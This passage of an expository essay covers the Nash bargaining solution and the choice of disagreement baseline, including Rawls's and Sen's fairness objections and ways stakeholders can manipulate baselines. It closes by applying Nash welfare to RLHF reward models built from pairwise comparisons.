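which is largest at q = 0. Person 1 never gets the preferred item, only because their numbers are 2 points higher. With the uniform lottery as the baseline, person 1's zero is 2.5 and person 2's is 0.5. Any probability other than one half would put somebody below their baseline, so the designer tosses a coin.

A stakeholder might subtract 4 points from every option to make a compromise look worthless. Measuring gains from one named option, or from the average of the options, restores the original gains. The stakeholder can still misreport how good the named option is compared with the others.

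### When someone ends up at or below zero

The coin toss gives both people exactly their baseline, so its product is zero, yet it is the right answer under that baseline. The product alone can't identify it. Under Aldridge's definition, an outcome also scores zero whenever anyone falls below their baseline, so the coin toss would tie with every unfair lottery. Aziz and Brown instead exclude every outcome that leaves anyone below their baseline, so only the coin toss remains.

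Excluding outcomes that leave anyone below their baseline works only if at least one outcome satisfies everyone. Suppose two people splitting a unit have baselines of 0.8 and 0.6. Giving them 0.6 and 0.4 leaves each 0.2 short, and the losses multiply to 0.04. Throwing the whole unit away leaves losses of 0.8 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.48, so software that maximizes the raw product would throw it away. A designer should check that the baselines can all be met at once before computing any products, and lower them if they can't.

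Even with attainable baselines, exclusion can be too strict. One person who is satisfied with very little in the present arrangement, but would lose slightly from any change, can block large gains for thousands. A floor makes the rule less strict by treating every gain below some small positive number as that number. With a floor of 0.1, an outcome with gains of 0 and 40 has a product of 4, while one with gains of 2 and 1 has a product of 2. The first outcome is chosen even though person 1 gains nothing from it.

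But a fixed floor makes scale matter again. If person 1 multiplies their utilities by 10, the products are 4 and 20, and person 1 gets the outcome they prefer. Adding a small constant to every gain causes the same problem. The designer can avoid it by setting each person's floor as a fraction of their own largest gain, so that the floor changes in proportion to their utilities. A floor of 1% gives products of 0.8 and 2 before the rescaling and 8 and 20 after it, so the second outcome wins both times. At 10% the two outcomes tie both times, because person 2's gain of 1 from the second outcome is also raised to their floor of 4. The designer may then choose either outcome. The fraction determines how much others must gain before the designer may leave someone with nothing, so choosing it is a moral decision that no invariance property can settle.

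If three people want two indivisible goods and an empty bundle counts as zero, every allocation leaves someone with nothing, so every product of utilities is zero. The usual tie-break in fair division is to give as many people as possible a positive utility and then maximize the product of their utilities. That avoids wasting the goods, but it may not determine whom to leave out. When the three value the goods alike, a lottery that gives each a two-thirds chance of a good is better, because it makes every expected utility positive.

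### Should bargaining power count?

Braithwaite used a method somewhat different from Nash's and gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls objected that Matthew got more only because he better tolerated the two of them playing at once. Luke would get more if he were the one who could bear the noise.

Rawls then changed the example so that Matthew plays jazz drums and doesn't care whether Luke's violin is audible. Playing together is now worth 1 to Matthew, the same as playing alone, so a baseline of "both play" sets $d_1 = 1$. Any schedule that gives Matthew less than every evening leaves him below that baseline, so Luke has to give up playing his violin and gets only an end to the clash in return. Rawls wrote, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

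Rawls accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how amoral egoists might behave, but he thought it was a mistake to take the parties' preferences and positions as given and call the result fair. He asked instead which principles people would accept for judging complaints if those principles would also bind them in future cases they couldn't foresee. Nobody could then tailor a principle to their present position. He kept this view in later work. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which he requires a fair agreement to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

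Amartya Sen raised a similar objection about households. The partner who would fare worse after a separation tends to get a worse deal while the couple stays together. If the two are splitting one unit of a good, lowering that partner's baseline by 0.2 reduces their share by 0.1. Sen found this plausible as a prediction but odd as a standard of justice, because it gives people less because they are vulnerable.

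Defenders of a bargaining baseline reply that people need a reason to accept the result. Someone who does worse under an agreement than without one will probably refuse it or break it later. Treutlein uses this argument against normalizing everyone's utilities and adding them up, which can leave some parties worse off than they would be with no compromise. The argument is especially strong in Treutlein's setting, where nobody could enforce an agreement.

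Rawls agreed that gains should be measured from a baseline. In his 1958 essay, an inequality is acceptable only if everyone affected has reason to prefer the practice with it to the practice without it, and larger gains for some cannot outweigh losses for others. But his baseline is equal liberty. The two sides disagree about whether the baseline should describe what people could get by using their power or what they could claim as equals.

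Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, offers a defense based on fairness instead of acceptance. Under its weak principle of impartiality, an outcome is unjust if another feasible outcome, with the two people's positions swapped, would be better for both positions. X = (4, 2) fails this test because Y with the positions swapped is (5, 3). Applying the principle requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Mariotti believes such comparisons have true answers, but that an arbitrator usually can't discover them. A cautious arbitrator would therefore want a choice that passes the test whatever the true scales are.

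Among rules that ignore scale, only the Nash solution never picks an outcome that is worse in both positions than another feasible outcome with its gains swapped. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, and neither swapping nor rescaling changes which outcome that is. A swapped outcome that was better in both positions would have a larger product, so there can't be one. Mariotti shows that if a rule picks anything else, its pick fails this test under some choice of scales. One well-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives both people the same fraction of the most that each could gain. In one of Mariotti's examples, it picks gains of about 0.78 and 0.69 when 0.725 and 0.8 are also feasible. Swapping the second pair gives 0.8 and 0.725, which is better in both positions.

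But Mariotti applies the test to gains over the disagreement point, and so takes that point as settled. With person 1's baseline at 2.5, the gains are (1.5, 2) from X and (0.5, 5) from Y. If person 1's true gains are 3.5 times larger, the pairs become (5.25, 2) and (1.75, 5). Swapping the positions in X gives (2, 5.25), which beats Y in both positions, so the same principle now rules out Y. The defense gives a good reason to multiply gains once the designer has a fair baseline, but it doesn't answer Rawls, who denied that the baseline was fair. Mariotti also quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who thought it a misunderstanding to read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration.

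The argument from acceptance is stronger when people can walk away. A landlord who can enforce a schedule doesn't need to reward Matthew for tolerating noise. But two countries negotiating a tariff can each refuse to sign, and a designer who ignores that may end up with no agreement.

The designer can also use one baseline as a constraint and another as the zero for the product. The constraint is that neither party gets less than he could secure alone, while the zero is chosen on moral grounds. If the security levels are 0.2 for Matthew and 0 for Luke, and the zero is "receiving nothing", each gets half the evenings. Matthew's power to make noise guarantees him a fifth of the evenings but doesn't raise his share above half. If Luke's playing didn't disturb Matthew at all, as in Rawls's version with the drums, Matthew's security level would be 1, and no choice of zero would help Luke.

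## How stakeholders can move the baseline

Stakeholders who know how the designer sets the baselines can try to raise their own or lower other people's. They can exaggerate what they would get without an agreement, misreport the preferences from which the designer computes a baseline, threaten to make the outcome of disagreement worse, or add options to the list. Threats and extra options can work even when every report is true, so detecting false reports won't prevent all of this manipulation.

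### Overstating an outside option

When two people split one unit, the share formula gives a person 0.1 more for claiming an outside option that is 0.2 better. Other bargaining rules also reward this claim. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined the best-known rules and found that they all give a party more if its disagreement payoff rises while everything else stays the same. Economists call this property disagreement point monotonicity.

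The property seems reasonable when the outside option is real. Van Damme and Lang (2024) point out in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* that it underlies the advice in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* that bargainers should improve their best alternative to an agreement. But if nobody can check whether an alternative exists, a bargainer gains as much by inventing a better one as by finding one.

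Suppose each person would really get 0.2 without an agreement. If both report this honestly, they split the unit equally. If person 1 claims 0.4 instead, they get 60%. If person 2 then claims 0.4 as well, the split is equal again, but each could still gain by claiming more. If person 2's claim stays fixed, person 1's share rises with their own claim until the two claims add up to 1, when each gets exactly what they claimed. If the claims add up to more than 1, no split satisfies both, and each gets only 0.2.

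Claims of 0.7 and 0.3 are therefore an equilibrium, because neither person can do better by changing only their own claim. So are claims of 0.5 each, or any other pair that adds up to 1 and gives both at least 0.2. The claims now work as demands, as in a game Nash studied, where two people make simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it demands and get the status quo if the demands are incompatible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that every efficient split that leaves both at or above the status quo is an equilibrium of this game, and that some equilibria end in disagreement. The designer who asked for outside options learns very little about them, and may end up with no agreement.

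In a larger group, one person's exaggeration can also help people who have made no claim. Thomson considered a stronger property, that only the party whose disagreement payoff rises should gain, and found that bargaining solutions don't generally have it. Suppose three people share a radio, and two like the first station and one likes the second. With baselines of zero, Nash welfare gives the first station two thirds of the time. If one of its fans claims a baseline of 0.2, the station's share rises to about 71%, and the other fan gains just as much. People with similar interests can therefore benefit from having the most convincing of them make the claim.

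The obvious safeguard is to ask for evidence of any outside option, such as a written competing offer, and to give the option no weight without it.

### Misreporting preferences to raise a computed baseline

A designer can compute each person's baseline from their reported preferences instead of asking about their outside options. One such baseline is the person's average utility under a uniform lottery over the options, and people can still raise it by misreporting which options they like.

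Aziz and Brown prove this for their lottery among five people who value each item at 1 or 0. A person's baseline is then the fraction of the items they say they like. Person 2 likes only item 1 but claims to like item 2 as well.

| Person | Items they really like | Baseline if all are honest | Chance of a liked item if all are honest | Baseline after person 2 lies | Chance of a really liked item after person 2 lies |
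|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The lie works because it doubles person 2's baseline. With utilities of 0 and 1, the division with the largest product of gains also raises the smallest gains as far as possible, so the rule gives the first four people equal gains where possible. They share two items, and after the lie their baselines add up to 1, which leaves 1 to divide, or 0.25 each. Person 2 therefore appears to be entitled to 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. Persons 3 and 4 take 90% of item 2 between them, so person 2 gets the remaining 10% and another 55% from item 1. Person 2 has no use for the 10% of item 2 but benefits from the extra 5 percentage points of item 1. Persons 1, 3 and 4 lose 5 percentage points each.

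Person 2 has to choose the lie carefully. If they claimed to like item 3 instead, which nobody else needs, the rule would give them item 3 for certain and give person 1 all of item 1. A liar gains only by claiming to like an item that others are competing for, so they have to know something about the others' preferences.

The reports after the lie match those in the earlier example of envy. Aziz and Brown call the envy especially surprising because closely related rules avoid it even when people can report any utilities.

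A baseline of zero removes both the envy and the incentive to lie in this setting. If people report only which items they like and the designer measures from zero, Aziz and Brown's results imply that no person or group can gain by misreporting. They expect their negative findings to hold for any other disagreement point, but by their own results zero is an exception. The drawback is that people can no longer say how much they like an item. If they can, some misreports of relative value benefit the person making them even when the baseline is zero.

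### Making threats

Stakeholders can also change what would really happen without an agreement. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each party first commits to what they will do if the talks fail, and these commitments determine the disagreement point. The parties then bargain, and the outcome is the one that maximizes the product of their gains over that point.

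In the split of one unit, the shares depend only on the difference between the baselines. Suppose person 1 threatens an action that would leave them worse off by 0.1 and person 2 worse off by 0.3. The difference then rises by 0.2 in person 1's favor, and person 1 gets 0.1 more. Because the two reach an agreement, the threat is never carried out and person 1 doesn't lose the 0.1. A person gains in this way from any threat that would hurt the other party more than themselves.

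For Matthew and Luke, the share formula gives Matthew the following share of the evenings for each pair of threats.

| | Luke threatens to play | Luke threatens to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew threatens to play | 80% | 100% |
| Matthew threatens to stay silent | 0% | 30% |

Matthew and Luke each do better by threatening to play, whatever the other threatens, and they settle on 80%. In a threat game like this, one party's gain is the other's loss, and Binmore and colleagues report Nash's result that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

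Treutlein gives an example in which a threat leaves its victim worse off than no negotiation would. Two parties get 3 each when they act independently, and the Nash solution with that baseline gives them 4 each. But one party can threaten an action that would reduce their own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If the threatened outcome becomes the baseline, the Nash solution gives 4.75 to the party who made the threat and 2.5 to the other.

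These results assume that the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats. If the talks failed, Luke would want to stay silent after all. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling and doubt that people can often make such commitments. Without them, an opponent can dismiss a threat as bluster unless carrying it out would serve the threatener's interest. Treutlein adds that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so they should not use a threatened outcome as the baseline for their gains, even if the other side has committed to it. But telling coercion from an ordinary refusal to trade requires a view of what would normally happen. For example, a supplier who says that deliveries will stop may be making a threat or ending a favor.

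Checking the facts doesn't help if a threat is real. The designer can instead ignore any changes the parties made to the fallback after they learned that it would count. This also discourages parties from wasting resources on outside options they will never use. Otherwise, someone who can improve their own outside option by 0.2 by giving up 0.05 will do so, because it gains them 0.1 in the split.

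### Adding options to the list

If each person's zero is their worst available outcome, the list of options determines the baselines. Suppose the list contains X = (4, 2), Y = (3, 5) and Z = (0, 0). Both baselines are 0, and Y wins with a Nash product of 15 to X's 8. Person 1 prefers X and nominates a new option, W = (1, −8).

Person 2's baseline falls to −8, so they now gain 10 from X and 13 from Y. The products are 4 × 10 = 40 and 3 × 13 = 39, so X wins even though nobody has lied. The worse an option is for someone else, the more it helps the person who nominates it. Person 1 also runs no risk of ending up with W, because it gives person 2 a gain of zero and therefore has a product of zero.

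Person 2 can respond by nominating an option worth −1 to person 1 and 0 to person 2. This raises the products to 50 for X and 52 for Y, so Y wins again. Person 1 can then nominate an option that is even worse for person 2. Each round shifts weight toward whoever has pushed the other's worst outcome lower.

When the baseline is an average over the listed options, stakeholders can also move it by adding options. Suppose the designer uses the uniform lottery over X, Y and Z as the baseline and can choose a lottery as the outcome. The lottery that maximizes the Nash product gives X a one-in-nine chance and Y the rest. If person 1 gets three near-copies of X onto the list, person 1's average rises from 2.33 to 3.17 and person 2's falls from 2.33 to 2.17. The maximizing lottery then gives X and its copies a combined five-in-nine chance.

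The designer can prevent both tricks by computing the baselines from the original list of options and not recomputing them when people nominate more. A new option can still win if it is good enough, but it can't change anybody's zero. This protects the process only if no stakeholder controls the original list.

### When only the stakeholder knows the outside option

Van Damme and Lang prove that, for two people, it is often impossible to design a rule that draws out the truth about outside options and still rewards people for good ones. In their model, both people know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them, and both know that some agreement would be better for both than disagreement. Only what each would get from disagreement is private. A rule asks each person for this disagreement payoff and then selects an agreement, a lottery over agreements, or no agreement.

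The rule is efficient if it always produces a Pareto optimal agreement. It is incentive-compatible if honesty is the best choice for each person when the other is honest, which is a weaker demand than strategyproofness. An efficient and incentive-compatible rule must give each person the same expected utility whatever their outside option is, provided that one of two conditions holds:

- The two outside options are statistically independent.
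- The Pareto frontier is linear, and the prior has full support. A linear frontier means that utility passes from one person to the other at a constant rate, as it does when they split one unit. Full support means that every combination of possible outside options has some chance of occurring.

Maximizing the product of gains over reported outside options is efficient, and when people split one unit, it gives more to those who report better outside options. It therefore can't be incentive-compatible under either condition.

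The reason is simplest when the outside options are independent. An efficient rule never ends in disagreement, so nobody receives their outside option. Two people who differ only in their outside options therefore have the same preferences over what the rule can give them. If claiming 0.4 led to a better agreement on average than claiming 0.2, both would claim 0.4. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the frontier, and it also holds for more than two people.

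With a linear frontier, a rule can't exploit correlation between the two people's outside options, even though correlation means that an honest person and a liar expect different reports from the other side. The designer can rescale the utilities so that they always add up to 1, which turns reporting into a game in which one person's gain is the other's loss. Each person then has a way of choosing reports, possibly at random, that guarantees them a certain average, and the two guaranteed amounts add up to 1. Person 1 can use this strategy whatever their true outside option is, so for honesty to be their best choice, it must always give them at least the guaranteed amount. If honesty gave them more for some outside options, person 2 would get less than their own guaranteed amount on average, which is impossible. So each person's average is exactly the guaranteed amount, whatever their outside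 option.

In van Damme and Lang's example, two people must decide which of them gets a dollar they can't divide, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If the dollar has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, a person who is neutral toward risk values the 25 cents at 0.25, while a more cautious person might value them at 0.4. If both values were public, the Nash solution would give the cautious person the dollar with probability (1 + 0.4 − 0.25)/2, or 57.5%. When attitudes to risk are private, both people therefore have a reason to sound cautious. If both are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement, any rule that is efficient, incentive-compatible and symmetric must be a coin toss.

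The theorem fails when some combinations of outside options are impossible. Suppose one of two people has an outside option of 0.3 and the other has 0.1, but the designer doesn't know who has which. The designer can give 60% to the person who claims 0.3 and cancel the deal if both make the same claim. The person with 0.1 gets 40% by being honest and would get only 0.1 by lying. The deal never falls through when both are honest, so the rule is efficient. But if both could have 0.3, even rarely, the rule would sometimes cancel a good deal between honest people.

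It can also fail when the frontier isn't linear, though only if both people have at least three possible types. In van Damme and Lang's example, one agreement is worth 0.7 to each person, whereas a coin toss between their favorites is worth only 0.5. A person with a strong position almost always faces someone with a weak one, and the rule gives the strong person 0.75 and the weak person about 0.58. If both claim to be strong, one of them gets everything, and neither can predict which. A weak person who pretends to be strong will therefore probably face this gamble and can expect about 0.5. The gamble punishes liars but is still efficient, because giving everything to one person is Pareto optimal.

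The theorem can fail even on a linear frontier when there are three people and their outside options are correlated. If those options tend to be alike, a rule can make honesty attractive by favoring the two people whose reports agree.

A designer who accepts occasional disagreement has more room. Suppose the outside options are independent, and compare two people whose outside options are x and a better one, y. Let U(x) and U(y) be the expected utilities they get by being honest, and let q be the probability that a claim of y ends without an agreement. If the person with x claims y, they get the same as an honest claimant except when there is no agreement, when they get x instead of y. Their expected utility is then U(y) − q(y − x). For honesty to be at least as good, q must satisfy

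$$q \ge \frac{U(y) - U(x)}{y - x}$$

A claim to a good outside option is worth rewarding only to the extent that making it risks the whole deal. Suppose person 1's outside option is either 0.1 or 0.3, and person 2's is known to be 0.1. The designer offers person 1 a choice between half the unit for certain and 54% of it with a 10% risk that the deal collapses, leaving both with their outside options. If person 1's outside option is 0.3, the risky offer is worth 0.516, so person 1 takes it. If it is 0.1, the risky offer is worth only 0.496, and person 1 prefers the safe half. When person 1 takes the risky offer, their expected utility is 0.016 higher than with the safe half, but person 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.424.

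Larger rewards for a better outside option require much more frequent disagreement. For people's expected utility to rise by half of any improvement in their outside option, as in the share formula, the better claim has to end in disagreement at least half the time. For both people to expect the same gain over their outside options, whatever those are, the better claim must always end in disagreement (q = 1). Van Damme and Lang prove that, with independent outside options and no money to transfer, such a rule leaves everyone with no more than their outside option.

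They also doubt that even a small risk of disagreement is workable. When the rule requires the parties to walk away, both can see that an agreement would be better, so they will want to renegotiate. If they expect to, the risk no longer deters anyone from lying.

All this assumes that the value of each agreement is public. In *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018) consider a broad class of methods in which the parties report those values too. They prove that if such a method always reaches a Pareto optimal outcome, as the Nash solution does, a party who knows the other's preferences can manipulate it.

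### What the remedies give up

**Fixing the baseline before anyone reports** makes claims about outside options pointless. In the linear case the designer loses little, since no efficient and incentive-compatible rule could have rewarded a better outside option. Van Damme and Lang also point out that nobody has to reveal sensitive information.

With a fixed split, some people may walk away. Someone who can get 0.6 elsewhere has no reason to accept an equal split. If either person might have an outside option of 0.6, though never both at once, no fixed split is acceptable in every case. Van Damme and Lang show that, on a linear frontier, no rule that is efficient for every pair of reports can solve this problem. The designer must either accept that people will sometimes fail to agree or have the power to impose an agreement.

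The designer must also decide whether to fix the baseline as a number or as a named outcome. If it is a number, scale matters again. Suppose person 1's baseline is 1 and person 2's is 0, so that Y beats X by 10 to 6. If person 1 divides their reported utilities by 2.5, X wins by 1.2 to 1. Fixing a named outcome avoids this, but the designer has to learn that outcome's value from the reports, and person 1 can exaggerate it. Dividing goods is easier. If each person reports a value for every item, and a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, the empty bundle is worth zero on any scale and nobody can subtract a constant from every other bundle.

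**Relying on verifiable facts** lets real outside options count. A buyer can show a written offer from another supplier, and an employee can show a contract. But the document proves only the terms of the offer, not how much the holder values it. The rule ignores advantages that leave no paperwork, such as living near family, so it favors people whose alternatives are easy to document. It also rewards people who spend money improving their alternatives or carry out real threats, unless the designer uses facts from before the process began.

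**Counting only credible outside options** follows from models of how people actually bargain. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two people who take turns making offers. In one version they want to agree because delay is costly, and in the other because the talks might break down. As this pressure becomes very small, both versions approach the Nash solution, but the right disagreement point depends on the source of the pressure. If the pressure comes from delay, the zero is what each party gets while the talks continue. In a strike, for example, that is what the workers and the firm receive during the strike, not what they could get by parting for good.

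An outside option, which a party has to leave the talks to take, works differently. Suppose person 1 would get half the unit by bargaining and has an outside option of 0.3. Threatening to leave for 0.3 isn't credible, so person 2 can ignore it. If the option is worth 0.6, person 2 has to offer 0.6 but no more. The table assumes that both people get nothing while they argue and that person 2 has no outside option.

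| Person 1's outside option | Share if it is the baseline | Share if it counts only when credible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90% |

Under this rule, exaggerating an outside option makes no difference as long as the claim stays at or below 0.5, so the designer needs to check only claims above that. Above 0.5, each additional 0.1 claimed gains the claimant 0.1, compared with 0.05 if the outside option were the baseline. Someone with a true option of 0.3 who claims 0.9 without being caught gains 0.4, compared with 0.3 if the outside option were the baseline.

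The rule gives up some of the protection that a baseline provides. A person with an outside option of 0.5 gets exactly 0.5 and gains nothing from the agreement, while person 2 gains 0.5. The rule also depends on details of the negotiation that a designer may not know. If outside events could end the talks against both parties' wishes, what each would get in that case does affect the zero. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues report that when people negotiate by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses an offer, threats to leave are credible in some equilibria but not in others. When three patient people take turns making proposals, any split can be an equilibrium, so the designer can no longer use the models to work out what each person would get by bargaining.

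## Applying Nash welfare to rewards learned from comparisons

AI developers rarely ask people to state their utilities. In RLHF, a person usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer fits a reward function to many such choices. A designer who wants to multiply several stakeholders' rewards has to start from what can be inferred from those choices.

### What pairwise choices reveal

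Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are a person's rewards for responses a and b, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person picks a as

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
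| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Software fits the rewards by finding the values that make people's actual choices most probable. If someone picks A over B in 82 of 100 comparisons, the best fit puts A's reward about 1.5 above B's.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Adding 1 or 1,000 to all of a person's rewards changes none of the probabilities, so no amount of comparison data can show where that person's zero lies. Nash welfare multiplies people's rewards, so adding a constant to one person's rewards can change which option has the largest product, even though it never changes which has the largest sum.

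The problem can be worse with many prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt, so the unknown constant could differ between prompts. If the designer averages each person's reward over all prompts and then multiplies the averages, those constants combine into one unknown number per person. But the designer has to set each person's zero separately for every prompt if the rewards for each response are multiplied first and the products then averaged.

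Fan and colleagues multiply users' rewards together before averaging over outcomes, which guards against policies that always leave someone with nothing. Suppose a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, gives two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The geometric mean of their average rewards is 0.5, although one user gets nothing in either outcome. Multiplying first gives the policy a score of zero. With learned rewards, this protection requires many more decisions about where to set the zero.

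Comparisons fix a scale of sorts, since a difference of 3 predicts more consistent choices than a difference of 1.5, but this scale doesn't measure how much people care. Fitted reward differences are larger for a careful labeler than for a distracted one with the same tastes. If 82% of a group's members always pick A and the rest always pick B, the group's fitted difference is 1.5, however strongly each member feels. The designer therefore has a reason to want scale invariance even when everyone answers honestly.

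### A method that adds a constant

Zhong and colleagues circulated their method in March 2024 and revised the paper in 2026. They record which party made each comparison, where a party can be one person or a group with several labelers. Party m's reward for response a to prompt s is

$$R_m(s,a) = \theta_m \cdot \phi(s,a) + C_0$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and the response, such as a pretrained model's internal representation of them. The list $\theta_m$ gives the weight that party m puts on each number. The constant $C_0$ is the same for every party and cancels out of every comparison.

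The method first fits all the parties' weights together. It assumes that each party's weights combine a few shared underlying tastes, so one party's comparisons help to estimate another's rewards. It then finds a range of weights for each party that are plausible given the data, and picks the policy whose lowest Nash welfare across those weights is highest. This pessimism guards against responses that look good only because nobody has compared anything like them.

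Zhong and colleagues bound how far the chosen policy's Nash welfare can fall short of the best, under assumptions about how well the data cover the options. The bound halves when the number of comparisons per party quadruples, and it shrinks at the same rate if the designer maximizes the average or the minimum instead. In a simulation with 24 parties and 729 possible policies, their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did. Pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward function left a large shortfall no matter how much data they added.

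The constant $C_0$ keeps rewards positive. Zhong and colleagues limit the length of $\theta_m$ to B and the length of $\phi$ to L, so the learned part of the reward lies between −BL and BL, and they require $C_0$ to be larger than BL. They remark that different values of $C_0$ may select different policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen. The theorems therefore cover how well the method finds the best policy for a given zero, but not which zero to use.

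The requirement also makes the zero depend on $B$, a technical setting. A designer who is unsure how strong people's preferences are may choose a large $B$ to be safe. That forces $C_0$ up, which lowers the zero. When the zero is far below all the rewards, the product ranks policies almost as the sum does.

### How a fixed constant makes inflation pay

The following example is not from Zhong and colleagues' paper. Two parties have learned rewards of (2.5, 0) for response A and (1, 1) for response B, before the designer adds the constant. Adding it gives these products:

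$$\text{A: } (2.5 + C_0)\,C_0 = C_0^2 + 2.5\,C_0 \qquad \text{B: } (1 + C_0)^2 = C_0^2 + 2\,C_0 + 1$$

A's product is larger when $0.5\,C_0$ exceeds 1, so A wins if $C_0$ is above 2 and B wins if it is below 2. We can't tell from the comparisons which one wins, because party 1 picks A over B 82% of the time and party 2 picks B over A 73% of the time whatever the value of $C_0$.

Now set $C_0$ at 1 and multiply party 1's learned rewards by 10.

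| Party 1's learned rewards | A with the constant | B with the constant | Products | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as fitted | (3.5, 1) | (2, 2) | 3.5 against 4 | B |
| multiplied by 10 | (26, 1) | (11, 2) | 26 against 22 | A |

Party 1 gets its preferred response by inflating its rewards, which Nash welfare is supposed to prevent. This works because party 1's baseline is a fixed constant that doesn't scale with the rewards. If the constant also grew to 10, the products would be 35 and 40, and B would still win.

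Inflating by any factor above 2 is enough for party 1 to win, but the effect of inflation is limited here, unlike under the sum. With the constant included, A is worth 1.75 times as much as B to party 1, and B is worth twice as much as A to party 2. Inflating can raise party 1's ratio to almost 2.5 but no further, so party 1 could not win this way if B were worth three times as much as A to party 2. If party 1's learned reward for B is zero, the ratio can grow without limit.

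A labeler can inflate a reward difference without stating any numbers. Honest answers from party 1 would favor A about 82% of the time. If the labeler picks A every time, the best-fitting difference is infinite unless the rewards are limited. Picking A slightly more than 95% of the time would be enough to double the difference and give party 1 the outcome it wants. This is hard to detect because the labeler never has to pick the response they like less.

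Zhong and colleagues' bounds limit this kind of inflation. They would also rule out a constant of 1 here, since $C_0$ must exceed every learned reward that the bounds allow. But rewards that are all 1 lower fit the same comparisons equally well, giving (1.5, −1) for A and (0, 0) for B. Suppose the bounds keep learned rewards between −2 and 2, and the designer sets $C_0$ at 2.5. The products are then 4 × 1.5 = 6 for A and 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 for B, so B wins.

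Party 1 can now stretch its rewards by only a third, from 1.5 to 2, but this raises A's product to 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, which is enough for A to win. Party 1's labelers would have to pick A 88% of the time instead of 82%. Party 2 can respond by doubling its own rewards, which reduces A's product to 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 and makes B win again. Bounds therefore leave the most room for exaggeration to parties whose honest rewards are small.

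The designer can avoid the fixed constant by measuring every reward from a specified response, such as the one the current model would give. Suppose that response has learned rewards of (0, −0.5) in the original example. The gains are then (2.5, 0.5) from A and (1, 1.5) from B, with products of 1.25 and 1.5. Multiplying party 1's rewards by 10 gives products of 12.5 and 15, so B has the higher product both times. These gains are differences between rewards, which comparisons do reveal. But the designer must then accept the current model's responses as the status quo, with the drawbacks of that baseline.

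### Constants inside the logarithm

Programmers often add a small constant for a different reason, which is that the logarithm of zero is undefined. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, train language models that adapt their style to a user's social group but should answer factual questions equally well for every group. If $R_i$ is the total reward for group i, they maximize the average over groups of

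$$R_i + \lambda \ln(R_i + \epsilon)$$

where λ sets the weight of the Nash term and ε is a small positive constant.

The constant ε hardly matters when rewards are far above it. With ε at 0.01, increasing a reward from 1 to 2 adds about 0.69 to the logarithm, and so does increasing it from 10 to 20. Scale matters a great deal when rewards are close to zero. An increase from 0 to 0.01 also adds 0.69, but if the group's rewards are ten times larger, the same improvement is an increase from 0 to 0.1, which adds 2.4.

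The plain $R_i$ in front of the logarithm causes a larger departure from scale invariance. It makes the objective partly a sum of rewards, so a group whose rewards are multiplied by ten gets ten times the weight in that part, however small ε is. Groups can't exploit this in TriAlign because the developers score every group's answers by the same rules, but they could if they supplied the rewards themselves.

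A larger constant can be harmless for the same reason. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the power-mean family to decide whose preferences should get scarce human labels when an AI model guesses the rest. Each simulated person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels, so everyone is on the same scale, and the designer adds 0.5 before applying the exponent. The constant mainly weakens the priority for people whom the AI labels represent badly. With an exponent of −5, one of the two settings the paper compares, a small improvement for someone with utility 0.6 counts about 4 times as much as one for someone with utility 0.9. Without the constant, it would count about 11 times as much.

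In tests of the method, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. The method selects these comparisons before receiving any human answers, so a person can't attract more labels by answering strangely.

### Where to subtract the KL penalty

Developers usually penalize a model for drifting from a reference model, which is often the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Whether subtracting the penalty preserves scale invariance depends on which form of Nash welfare the designer subtracts it from.

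*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) includes the standard solution for a training step of this kind. The best new policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{s/\beta}$, where s is the response's score, and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1.

If the score is the sum of the logarithms of two parties' utilities, the multiplier is

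$$e^{(\ln u_1 + \ln u_2)/\beta} = (u_1 u_2)^{1/\beta}$$

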